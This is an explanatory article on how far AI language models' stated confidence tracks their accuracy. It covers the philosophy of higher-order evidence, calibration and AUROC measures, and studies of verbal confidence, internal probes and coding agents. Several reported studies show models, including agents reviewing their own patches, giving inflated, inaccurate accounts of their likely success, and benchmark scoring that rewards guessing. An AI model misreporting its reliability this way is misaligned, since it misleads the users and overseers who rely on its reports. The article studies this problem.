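# Self-undermining estimates of an AI system's own reliability

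## The problem of judging one's own judgement

A self-estimate is a system's judgement of how likely one of its answers, or a certain kind of answer, is to be right. Language models, the programs behind AI chat assistants, will give one as a percentage if a user asks. The percentage matters most to people who cannot easily check the answer and have to decide whether to act on it, look it up or ask somebody else. But the same model produces both the answer and the percentage, so a fault in the model can make both wrong.

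Philosophers studied this problem long before language models existed, mostly as it applies to people. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and rational belief, has a sizeable literature on how someone should respond to evidence that her own thinking has gone wrong. Much of that literature centers on one example.

### The hypoxia case

Hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, is a risk for mountaineers and for pilots of unpressurised aircraft. It degrades judgement, and its victims tend not to notice, because their reasoning still seems fine to them and they often feel particularly well. In *Lucky to be rational*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2008) imagined a pilot who has worked out that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii and then notices how high she is flying. David Christensen (2021) gives a fuller version in *Rationality for the Self-Aware*. Amelia is wondering whether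 she has enough fuel to reach Sitka, which is further than she had planned to fly. She knows the formula, sees her instruments clearly, and after some mental arithmetic is confident that the fuel will last. Then she sees from the altimeter that she is at 11,000 feet, where she knows the risk of hypoxia is high. Christensen stipulates that Amelia's arithmetic was perfect and that the thin air has not affected her.

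Amelia can't tell from her own thinking whether hypoxia has impaired it, because a pilot with hypoxia would find her own sums just as convincing. She is, in Christensen's phrase, "both judge and judged", because she can only assess the warning by thinking, and the warning is about her thinking.

Christensen's Independence principle requires a thinker to assess a challenge to her reasoning without relying on that reasoning. It rules out Amelia arguing that the readings show enough fuel, that this is exactly what she calculated, and that hypoxia has therefore not harmed her, at least on this question. Every step is true, but Christensen calls the argument "blatantly irrational" because it relies on the arithmetic that the altimeter gives her reason to distrust. A pilot whose arithmetic was badly wrong could make the same argument and be equally reassured.

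Philosophers disagree about what Amelia, a pilot, should believe about her fuel. In the version of the case that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, she knows that people doing such calculations at her altitude reach the right conclusion only 50% of the time. Some philosophers hold that it would be reckless to head out over the Pacific on those odds, so she should not be very confident. Others answer that a lack of oxygen in the cockpit has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank. The case has lasted because each observation is hard to deny on its own.

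Amelia's doubt is much narrower than the sceptic's. The sceptic asks us to prove that our faculties are sound without using them, and Christensen agrees with those who think rationality doesn't require this. Amelia has specific evidence against one kind of thinking at a particular altitude on a particular afternoon. Doubts about an AI system are usually narrow too, because they arise when someone counts its errors on a certain kind of question and finds too many.

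### A disputed dose

An AI assistant calculates a patient's drug dose and states 95% confidence in the result. When it stated 95% confidence in similar calculations in the past, it was right 70% of the time. Its user, a pharmacist, works out the dose from the same information and gets a different figure. How confident should the assistant now be in its dose, and what should it tell her?

The example contains two kinds of evidence. The patient's weight and the drug's dosing rules are first-order evidence, which bears directly on the question being answered, in this case the size of the dose. The record of 70% is higher-order evidence, which bears on whether the assistant reasoned soundly about the dose and contains no information about this patient or this drug.

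Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, traces the difference to two ways a thinker can go wrong. She may have too little evidence, or she may misjudge what her evidence supports. If somebody corrects the patient's weight in the file, the assistant should change the dose, but its earlier calculation may have been faultless given the figures it had. The record of 70% is a reason to worry that the assistant had all the evidence it needed and still drew the wrong conclusion.

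The force of higher-order evidence, unlike that of most ordinary evidence, also depends on who is using it. A corrected weight gives anyone a reason to recalculate, but the assistant's record gives the assistant a reason to doubt its own sum without giving the pharmacist any reason to doubt hers. Christensen illustrates this with a drug that ruins people's performance on logic puzzles while leaving them feeling normal. A person who learns that he has taken it should lose confidence in his solution, but a friend who knows the same facts and has not taken the drug need not lose confidence in hers. In a variant close to the present example, the drugged person has worked out a dose for a critically ill patient, and Christensen asks whether he could decently write the prescription without getting someone else to confirm it.

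The pharmacist's figure is evidence of both sorts. It is some evidence about the dose, since a competent person arrived at it. It is also evidence that somebody reasoned wrongly, because she and the assistant started from the same information and cannot both be right. In Christensen's own example, two friends with equally good records of mental arithmetic divide a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45, and the first becomes about as confident in her friend's answer as in her own. The dose example does not give the pharmacist's record, so the assistant cannot assume that she is exactly as reliable as it is.

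### Calibration and discrimination

The assistant's record shows poor calibration. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average confidence. A model can have either without the other. For example, suppose three models each answer ten dosing questions, getting seven right and three wrong.

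| Model | Confidence on the seven right answers | Confidence on the three wrong answers | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all | 70% on all | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 95% on all | 85% on all | 0.29 | 1 |
| C | 80% on four, 60% on three | 80% on one, 60% on two | 0 | 0.62 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, taken over groups of answers with similar confidence and weighted by the size of each group:

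ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in group b − mean confidence in group b|

where n_b is the number of answers in the group and N the number in all. Model B's seven answers at 95% were all right, a gap of 5 points. Its three answers at 85% were all wrong, a gap of 85. Weighted, that comes to (7 × 5 + 3 × 85) / 10, or 29 points.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the share of bets one would win by always betting that the right answer has the higher confidence. If three models each give seven right answers and three wrong ones, each model has 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to compare. Model A has equal confidence in both answers in every pair, so it scores 0.5,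 the same as chance. Model B has higher confidence in the right answer in all 21 pairs and scores 1. Model C has higher confidence in the right answer in 8 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 3, so it scores (8 + 5)/21, or 13/21.

The pharmacist can correctly infer from model A's estimates that about three doses in ten will be wrong, but not which ones. Model B's numbers are badly misleading at face value, since every answer it marked 85% was wrong, but once she has seen enough of its record she can recheck everything below 90% and catch every error. A record of outcomes is enough to correct B's scale. It can't help her find A's errors, because A gives every answer the same number, and relabelling that number doesn't distinguish one answer from another.

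Actual models show the same split. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that subtracts the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Its calibration error fell during training, but its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, did not improve. The model had shifted its stated confidence among a few favoured values until the average matched its accuracy. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three sources of confidence whose calibration errors, all between 0.035 and 0.043, were statistically indistinguishable. They differed in resolution, which measures how far accuracy differs between high-confidence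 and low-confidence answers. Consensus in the model's behaviour had more than double the resolution of verbal confidence. The three calibration errors came from somewhat different sets of questions, so they are less comparable than they look.

The assistant in the example, with its 25-point gap between confidence and accuracy, would be a poor performer on medical examination questions. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 2,000 such questions each and found average calibration errors between 0.06 and 0.127, with 85% to 91% of answers correct. Accuracy can be much lower on questions about dosing. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 230 everyday questions about two common painkillers, and they answered only 44.8% to 62.2% correctly.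 A 70% success rate is therefore not too harsh an assumption, though the size of the gap was chosen for clarity.

The record gives the assistant a reason to think that 95% is too high for answers of this kind. But it cannot show whether this particular dose is among the seven in ten that are right or the three in ten that are wrong, because the assistant gave every answer in the group the same 95%. In this example, only the pharmacist's disagreement is evidence about whether this dose is right.

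### Two ways for a self-estimate to undermine itself

Without the record, the assistant would have only its own impression of how good it is at such calculations. That impression would be problematic whether it was favourable or unfavourable, but for different reasons.

An AI system's favourable estimate of its own reliability comes from the system whose reliability is in doubt. A reliable system will probably report that it is reliable, but so will a system with an impairment that also hides its faults, as hypoxia does. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, a report that is equally likely in both cases leaves the odds between them unchanged, even if the report is true. Self-estimates are informative only to the extent that unreliable systems give lower ones than reliable systems do, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

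Asking the assistant the same question again does not solve this problem, because it can repeat a wrong answer. Kousar and colleagues sampled five answers to each question. For GPT-5.6-terra, the most consistent model, an average of 93.6% of the answers to a question matched the most common one, but the most common answer was right on 54.8% of the questions.

An unfavourable self-estimate gives reason to doubt the judgement that produced it. Suppose the assistant concludes that its judgement about dosing calculations is poor, including its judgement of how well it does them. If the conclusion is true, it came from poor judgement, so the assistant has less reason to accept it. Accepting a favourable estimate would not give the assistant this reason to doubt its source.

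Elga avoids this complication in a footnote by assuming, for simplicity, that hypoxia does not interfere with the pilot's reasoning about how to respond to the news that she has it. Without that assumption, she would have to doubt both her fuel arithmetic and the conclusion she draws from the altimeter. The disputed dose example partly avoids this problem, because a hospital can count the assistant's right and wrong doses without relying on the assistant's opinion of itself. The assistant still has to judge whether that record applies to the current case.

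Doubting oneself also raises a logical difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* points out that it is natural to say that there is a cat in the distance and that someone else is severely near-sighted, but peculiar to say the same of myself if my eyesight is all I have to go on. The same problem arises with degrees of confidence. Suppose the assistant is 95% confident in its dose and certain that this is its confidence. The probability it gives to "I am 95% confident and the dose is wrong" must then equal the probability it gives to the dose being wrong, which is 5%. If it concludes from its record that this dose has a 30% chance of being wrong, it can no longer coherently be 95% confident that the dose is right. But it can doubt whether its calculation supports the dose and still be confident in the dose without plain contradiction, since a badly supported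 answer may be true.

Philosophers have defended three main responses. Under calibrationism, the assistant should lower its confidence in the dose to its expected reliability on such calculations, which is 70% based on its record, before taking the pharmacist's figure into account. Under level-splitting, it can stay confident in the dose if the first-order evidence does support that dose, even while judging that its reasoning was probably unsound. The third response starts from self-trust, which is reliance on one's own faculties without an independent check, and allows the assistant to stand by its calculation until it has a specific reason not to.

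## How language models state their confidence and how far it tracks accuracy

The 95% confidence the assistant gave for its dose is one of several figures a hospital could get from the same model about the same answer. These figures can differ a lot, and which one best tracks accuracy depends on the model and the kind of question.

### Ways of getting an estimate

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If a multiple-choice question offers four doses labelled A to D, the probabilities of the four letters can serve as the model's confidence in each dose. Confidence is harder to measure when the model answers in its own words, because the probability of a single dose is split between phrasings such as "50 mg" and "fifty milligrams". Companies that sell access to their models often withhold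 the token probabilities.

Even with lettered options, researchers compute a model's confidence differently. Some use the raw probability of the chosen letter, while others divide it by the total for all the valid letters, which leaves out any probability that went to other words. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, calculated the calibration error of five small models both ways, and the results differed by 0.149 on average, which is more than the entire calibration error of many models.

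A model can also grade its own answer. The prompt contains the question, the proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False, and the model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the token for (A). Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) call this probability P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. In one version, the prompt also contains several of the model's other attempts at the question, for comparison.

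The same researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, trained a model to estimate from the question alone, before answering, the probability that it knows the answer. They call this estimate P(IK), for "I know". They had a model answer each training question 30 times and used the fraction of right answers as the target, so 20 right answers gave a target of 20/30. They then added an extra output to the model and trained it, together with the model, to predict the target. A probe is a similar method that takes less computation. It is a small classifier that estimates the probability of a right answer from the model's internal activations, the numbers computed on the way to an answer, without changing the model. Both methods use questions with known answers, so their estimates are based on an outside check, which is missing when a model is simply asked for a percentage.

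A user can get a model's stated confidence just by asking for it, either with the answer or in a later message. The user can ask for a number, for several guesses with a probability for each, or for a phrase such as "highly likely". Most recent studies use this method because it works with any model that can follow the instruction.

The last method measures output consistency. A researcher puts the same question to the model M more times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and counts how many of the new answers match the original:

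C = (1/M) Σ 1[new answer i = original answer]

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With free text, something has to decide which answers match. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) draws 50 answers to each question and has GPT-5.4 group those that mean the same thing. The simplest score is the share of the largest group, but the largest group in a sample tends to look bigger than it really is. A second score picks the most common answer in one half of the sample and measures its share in the other half.

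### What the first studies found

Kadavath's team tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed lettered options, the largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated across a wide range of subjects, and calibration improved with model size. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

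P(True) was poorly calibrated without worked examples in the prompt, and typically lay near 50%. With 20 examples it became reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were much more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. But models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers, or that the model may be overconfident about them.

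P(IK), a model's estimate of whether it knows an answer, can generalize poorly to new kinds of task. After the 52-billion-parameter model was trained on trivia alone, its estimates had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, but only 0.606 on predicting the last word of a passage and 0.624 on school mathematics problems, though they did very well on simple arithmetic. On tasks other than trivia, the estimates were mostly too low. Training on three more kinds of task, none of them school mathematics, raised the AUROC on school mathematics to 0.752, but the estimates there became too high.

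Nearly all of this work concerned models that had only been through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Chat assistants usually also go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. RLHF tends to concentrate probability on the model's favoured answer, even when the evidence doesn't justify it. Kadavath's team found that a model trained this way was very poorly calibrated, but that flattening all its probabilities with a single adjustment largely corrected the problem on three tests.

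In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked such assistants to state their confidence as a number. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.024, against 0.078 for the estimate from its probabilities. For ChatGPT the figures were 0.068 and 0.140. Asking for several guesses often reduced the error further. On science exam questions, ChatGPT's error fell from 0.234 with one guess to 0.065 with four. But on questions designed to invite common misconceptions, GPT-4's error was still 0.350 with one guess.

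Several of the companies did not reveal token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues asked each question ten times and used the share of answers that matched the most common one instead. Stated confidence therefore beat agreement among samples, rather than token probabilities themselves.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. When the models were simply asked for their confidence, GPT-3 had an average calibration error of 0.52 and an average AUROC of 0.51 across eight datasets, while GPT-4 had averages of 0.18 and 0.63. The stated confidence levels were mostly multiples of five between 80% and 100%. When GPT-4 worked step by step through school mathematics problems, it got 93.6% right and gave 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error was only 0.064, but its confidence couldn't help identify the mistakes because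 it was the same for every answer, as with model A in the dosing example.

Agreement among five answers did better, raising GPT-3.5's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.927 on the same mathematics problems, but only from 0.522 to 0.656 on questions of professional law. The choice of questions probably explains much of the conflict between the two studies. A slip in a calculation is likely to give a different wrong number each time, so disagreement exposes it. Tian's team mostly asked for facts, and a model that learned a wrong fact in training can repeat it ten times.

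### Stated confidence since 2025

A small study from September 2026 supports that explanation. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues put 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, and dropped one whose correct answer was disputed. The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 respectively, while agreement with three further answers reached only 0.765 and 0.790. All three further answers repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Sonnet 5's eight.

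An AUROC above 0.9 is far better than anything GPT-4 averaged in 2023, but these questions were trivia rather than professional law, and the two models made only 17 errors between them. P(True), which the researchers had the models write as a number, was less steady across models than stated confidence. It gave Sonnet 5 a slightly higher AUROC than stated confidence did, but for DeepSeek Flash it averaged 77.6% on answers that were right 90.9% of the time. Meyer and colleagues then kept the answers fixed and asked for the confidence again in equivalent words. The change in wording alone moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across an 80% threshold. A hospital that sent every dose with a confidence below 80% to a pharmacist would therefore check some doses and skip others because of how somebody had phrased the request.

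The largest recent comparison of well-known models gives a mixed picture. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact calculation, recall of particular words in famous books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain Madrid kiosk on a certain day. The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

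B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the confidence in answer i and yᵢ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, and guessing among four options with 25% confidence scores 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing with 25% confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small recent model, scored 0.367. Within each generation, larger models beat smaller ones. Opus 4.6 used the whole range of percentages and was, if anything, slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question, so it is no longer true that all models give high numbers regardless.

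However, the Brier score rewards both accuracy and well-judged confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. Had it given 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173, or 0.143, so varying its confidence improved its score by 0.040. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question answered only 70.5% correctly. Constant 70.5% confidence would have scored 0.208, but the volunteer scored 0.105, an improvement of 0.103. The volunteer's confidence was therefore a much better guide than the model's to which answers were right, although one person is a small sample.

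The stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol looks less promising when the model answers questions as an agent, working through many steps and using tools. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that in one condition the model gave 123 answers with confidence of 90% or more. Their average confidence was 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. In a second condition, with buried evidence, the model gave five answers with confidence below 90%, and four of those were wrong. That suggests its rare lower figures were informative, but they identified only four of 26 errors. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely.

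*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared generations of GPT, Claude and Gemini models as judges of other text. It found that the newer models' verdicts were more consistent with their stated confidence, at least with the paper's own prompts, though a verdict can be consistent with the model's confidence and still be wrong.

The most extreme recent figures come from small models. Karmakar and Chatterjee studied open-weight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and based their main results on five of them, using five versions of each prompt. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, the five models answered between 16% and 29% of the questions correctly. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities for the same answers. This suggests that the token probabilities at least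 partly reflected the difficulty of the questions, unlike the stated confidence. On four easier benchmarks, stated confidence was generally calibrated about as well as the token probabilities, or better.

Average confidence can exceed accuracy by no more than the share of wrong answers, so a model that gets most answers right can't have a gap of 78 points. For the same reason, a narrower gap in a stronger model is weak evidence of better self-assessment. GPT-5.6 Sol's high-confidence answers in the first condition were wrong 17.1% of the time, and its confidence was 15.6 points too high. That is close to the maximum possible, and proportionally it is close to the small models' overconfidence. Opus 4.6 shows that large models can do better. The small-model results are best read as a warning about hard questions, not as an estimate of the gap to expect from a current flagship. The same caution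 applies to Wang and colleagues' training experiment with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Kadavath's models were larger but are four years old.

Some apparent overconfidence comes from errors in marking. When Meyer and colleagues checked DeepSeek Flash's apparent mistakes by hand and corrected the marking, its accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9%. The automatic scorer had rejected "Hazell" because the key had "James Hazell". Karmakar and Chatterjee found a much larger error on a science test. Their scorer read only the first character of each response, which failed when the models reasoned before answering. It gave an average accuracy of 14.2%, while a better reading of the same responses gave 75.5%. Any study that relied on the first scorer would have reported enormous overconfidence. Some responses also contained no usable confidence number. With one phrasing, Mistral-7B almost never gave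 a readable confidence on three of the five datasets. An average over the remaining responses leaves those answers out without showing that they are missing.

### Agents judging their own work

A reliable estimate of success would be more useful for a change to a large program than for a trivia answer, because the change takes much longer to check. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested whether coding agents can provide one. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of realistic software problems in which automated tests decide whether a solution works. The average solution changes 107 lines across about four files.

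GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. A separate agent built on the same model then estimated the probability of success, so each model was judging another copy of itself. One version of the estimator made its estimate before work began, from only the task and the existing code. Another made estimates after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. A third reviewed the finished code change (the patch), and a fourth did the same but was told to look for bugs first. The estimators could read and search files but could not run the tests.

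| Model and success rate | Estimate | Average overestimate | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before the work | 35 points | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| | Review of the patch | 39 points | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| | Review looking for bugs | 26 points | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before the work | 77 points | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | Review of the patch | 55 points | 0.66 | 0.51 |
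| | Review looking for bugs | 40 points | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before the work | 37 points | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| | Review of the patch | 34 points | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| | Review looking for bugs | 20 points | 0.24 | 0.64 |

All of these estimates were far too high. Gemini succeeded on 22% of the tasks, but its reviewers predicted a 77% chance of success on average. Its estimates before starting work averaged 99%, so they could barely distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

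In all three models, the AUROC was slightly higher for estimates made before the work, from the problem alone, than for a reviewer's estimates made after seeing the patch, the opposite of what one would expect. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case the early estimate was 45%, citing the task's dependence on the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer gave 82% after reading a tidy-looking patch, which then failed.

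The evidence for this pattern is thin. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence intervals were 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it, so they mostly overlap. Even if the three models' results were independent, all three differences would point in the same direction by chance one time in four, and the results may not be independent because they come from the same 100 tasks. The overconfidence is well established, but the advantage of early estimates is a reasonable guess that needs a larger study.

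The models' estimates of their chance of success fell as they worked through a task. Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The fall doesn't seem to reflect poor progress, since Opus 4.5's confidence fell more on tasks where it succeeded (46 points) than on tasks where it failed (38 points). In GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini, the size of the fall had no significant relation to the outcome.

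Asking for bugs gave the best calibration of the three methods in the table for every model. In one task, an ordinary reviewer approved a one-line addition with 85% confidence. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, found that a later function would drop the new field, and gave 25%, and the patch failed. Looking for bugs lowered confidence more on failed patches than on successful ones for Gemini and Opus 4.5, but with so few successes neither result was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered confidence by about the same amount on both. Rescaling the ordinary reviewer's numbers against known outcomes brought the calibration error down to 0.01, much lower than bug-hunting achieved, without a second, more expensive review.

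The models were often wrong even when they agreed. Before the work began, all three were on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the estimators looked for bugs, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks and were correct on 38% of those. Favouritism towards their own work does not explain the overconfidence. In a smaller test of 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, and the estimates were too high in every pairing.

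### How grading rewards guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give two reasons why models produce plausible falsehoods, the errors usually called hallucinations. The first applies to pretraining. They imagine using a model to sort valid statements from errors, in an even mixture of the two, and prove that its own error rate when writing is tied to how badly it sorts:

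err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's statements that are false, err_sort is its error rate at sorting, and |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors. The last term, δ, measures a form of miscalibration in the model's probabilities, and the paper argues that pretraining makes it small. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't tell a right one from a wrong one unless the date appeared in its training text, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Good calibration in this sense doesn't prevent false answers, and in the formula it even raises the minimum error rate. A model could avoid errors by always writing "I don't know", but it would then be a poor model of the text.

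Later training could in principle teach a model to hold back when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models know the answers to six questions out of ten and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If one leaves those four blank and the other guesses, the first scores 6 and the second averages 7 points and three errors. Developers who choose models and training methods by such scores will favour the one that guesses. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight prominent benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench.

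This explains well why models answer when they should hold back, but it explains their high stated confidence less completely. On a test that marks only the answers, a guesser could write "25%" next to each guess and still score 7, so something else must raise the stated confidence. Xiong and colleagues suspect that models imitate people, who also tend to give round, high percentages. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* points to RLHF, on the grounds that it rewards confident answers whether or not they are right. Both explanations may be true, but neither has direct experimental support in these papers.

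Kalai's team want the main benchmarks to penalise wrong answers, because a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh all the existing benchmarks. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. With a three-point penalty, that threshold is 75%. But this scoring still ignores stated confidence, so a right answer given with 76% confidence earns the same as one given with 99%. The Brier score does distinguish between them, though Wang and colleagues' reward for Qwen3-8B, based on the same squared error, improved only calibration.

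## What the self-estimate is computed from and which errors it misses

Suppose the assistant misremembers a dosing rule and uses it to calculate a dose. If it then judges the dose by the same memory, the dose will match the misremembered rule, so the assistant's confidence will be high. A self-estimate can catch such an error only if it draws on something the assistant didn't use to produce the answer.

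### Signs of error inside the model

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), Orgad, Toker and colleagues trained probes to detect errors from language models' activations as the models answered questions. The most useful activations were at the words that carry the answer, such as a name or a number. In one comparison, a probe detected errors with an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.74 for the model's own assessment of whether its answer was true, so the activations held information about errors that the model's assessment left out. On some questions, a model kept writing a wrong answer even though a probe could pick out the right one from its activations. But probes trained on one kind of task did poorly on others, so the team had not found a general signal of truth.

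*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) measured a wider gap in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The model gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers to 1,000 trivia questions, although only 57.2% were right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for the spread of its probabilities for the first token of its response. Probes scored between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on the layer and token they read.

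Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the reason in the geometry of the activations. The activations at one layer are a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A linear probe finds a direction in that space along which some quantity rises. Miao and Ungar fitted one probe to how often a model answered a question correctly in repeated attempts, and another to its stated confidence. They compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer, though each direction predicted its own quantity fairly well on new questions.

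Two random directions in a space this large are also nearly at right angles, so the measured pair had little more in common than chance would produce. A second method found a closer link. It compared the average difference between high- and low-confidence cases with the average difference between high- and low-accuracy cases. Their cosine similarity reached 0.26 when the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, and fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked for a rating and a solution together. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but their prompt asked for the rating first, so the model gave it before writing any reasoning.

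Miao and Ungar then used a probe to predict the model's accuracy on each question, and shifted the model's activations along the confidence direction until its stated confidence matched the prediction. On mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 14.9 points to 3.7 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to read it out. This goes further than the experiment shows, because the probe was trained on answers marked against a key, which a model doesn't have when it is asked for a percentage. The experiment does show that someone with a record of right and wrong answers can extract more information about accuracy from the activations than the model's stated confidence conveys.

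Other work also attributes part of the error to how a model turns internal signals into a stated number. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a small circuit of connected components and reports that altering it substantially improves calibration. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training Llama-3-8B to state calibrated confidence cut its average overconfidence from 52.3 points to 4.5. The training mainly changed how the late layers turned activations into a confidence level. It moved wrong answers from high to low confidence instead of lowering confidence on every answer.

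### When the model computes its confidence

A model might compute its confidence only when asked for it, or while it is answering. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. A token's activations can't depend on later tokens, so the activations at the line break could not reflect the request.

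The researchers nevertheless found the model's confidence at the line break after the answer. Adding a "high confidence" direction to the activations there raised the rating, while adding it at the next token had no effect. Copying the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. When the researchers blocked attention to the question and answer as the model gave its rating, the rating changed no more often than in a control test. Blocking attention to the line break, with a short version of the prompt, changed up to 21% of ratings. The model seems to compute a confidence as it finishes the answer, store it just afterwards and retrieve it when asked for a rating.

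This stored confidence contained information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained up to 38%. Changing the activations just before the answer, which determine its first token, did not affect stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues describe the self-estimate as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Yet stated confidence was slightly worse than the token probabilities at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

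### Confidence and commitment

A later paper by the same lead author, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), suggests what the ingredient may be. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Each model then saw its answer and chose either to commit, which would send the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain and reply "I don't know". The models rated their confidence before they had any information about this choice.

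Stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format, its AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness. Token probabilities showed no such difference in the four models that answered without reasoning first. Token probabilities also separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68.

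Confidence could predict abstention better than correctness simply because the model abstains whenever its confidence is below some level. This could happen even if confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict and tested what was left. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. If the remainder had been further evidence of correctness, it should have predicted both.

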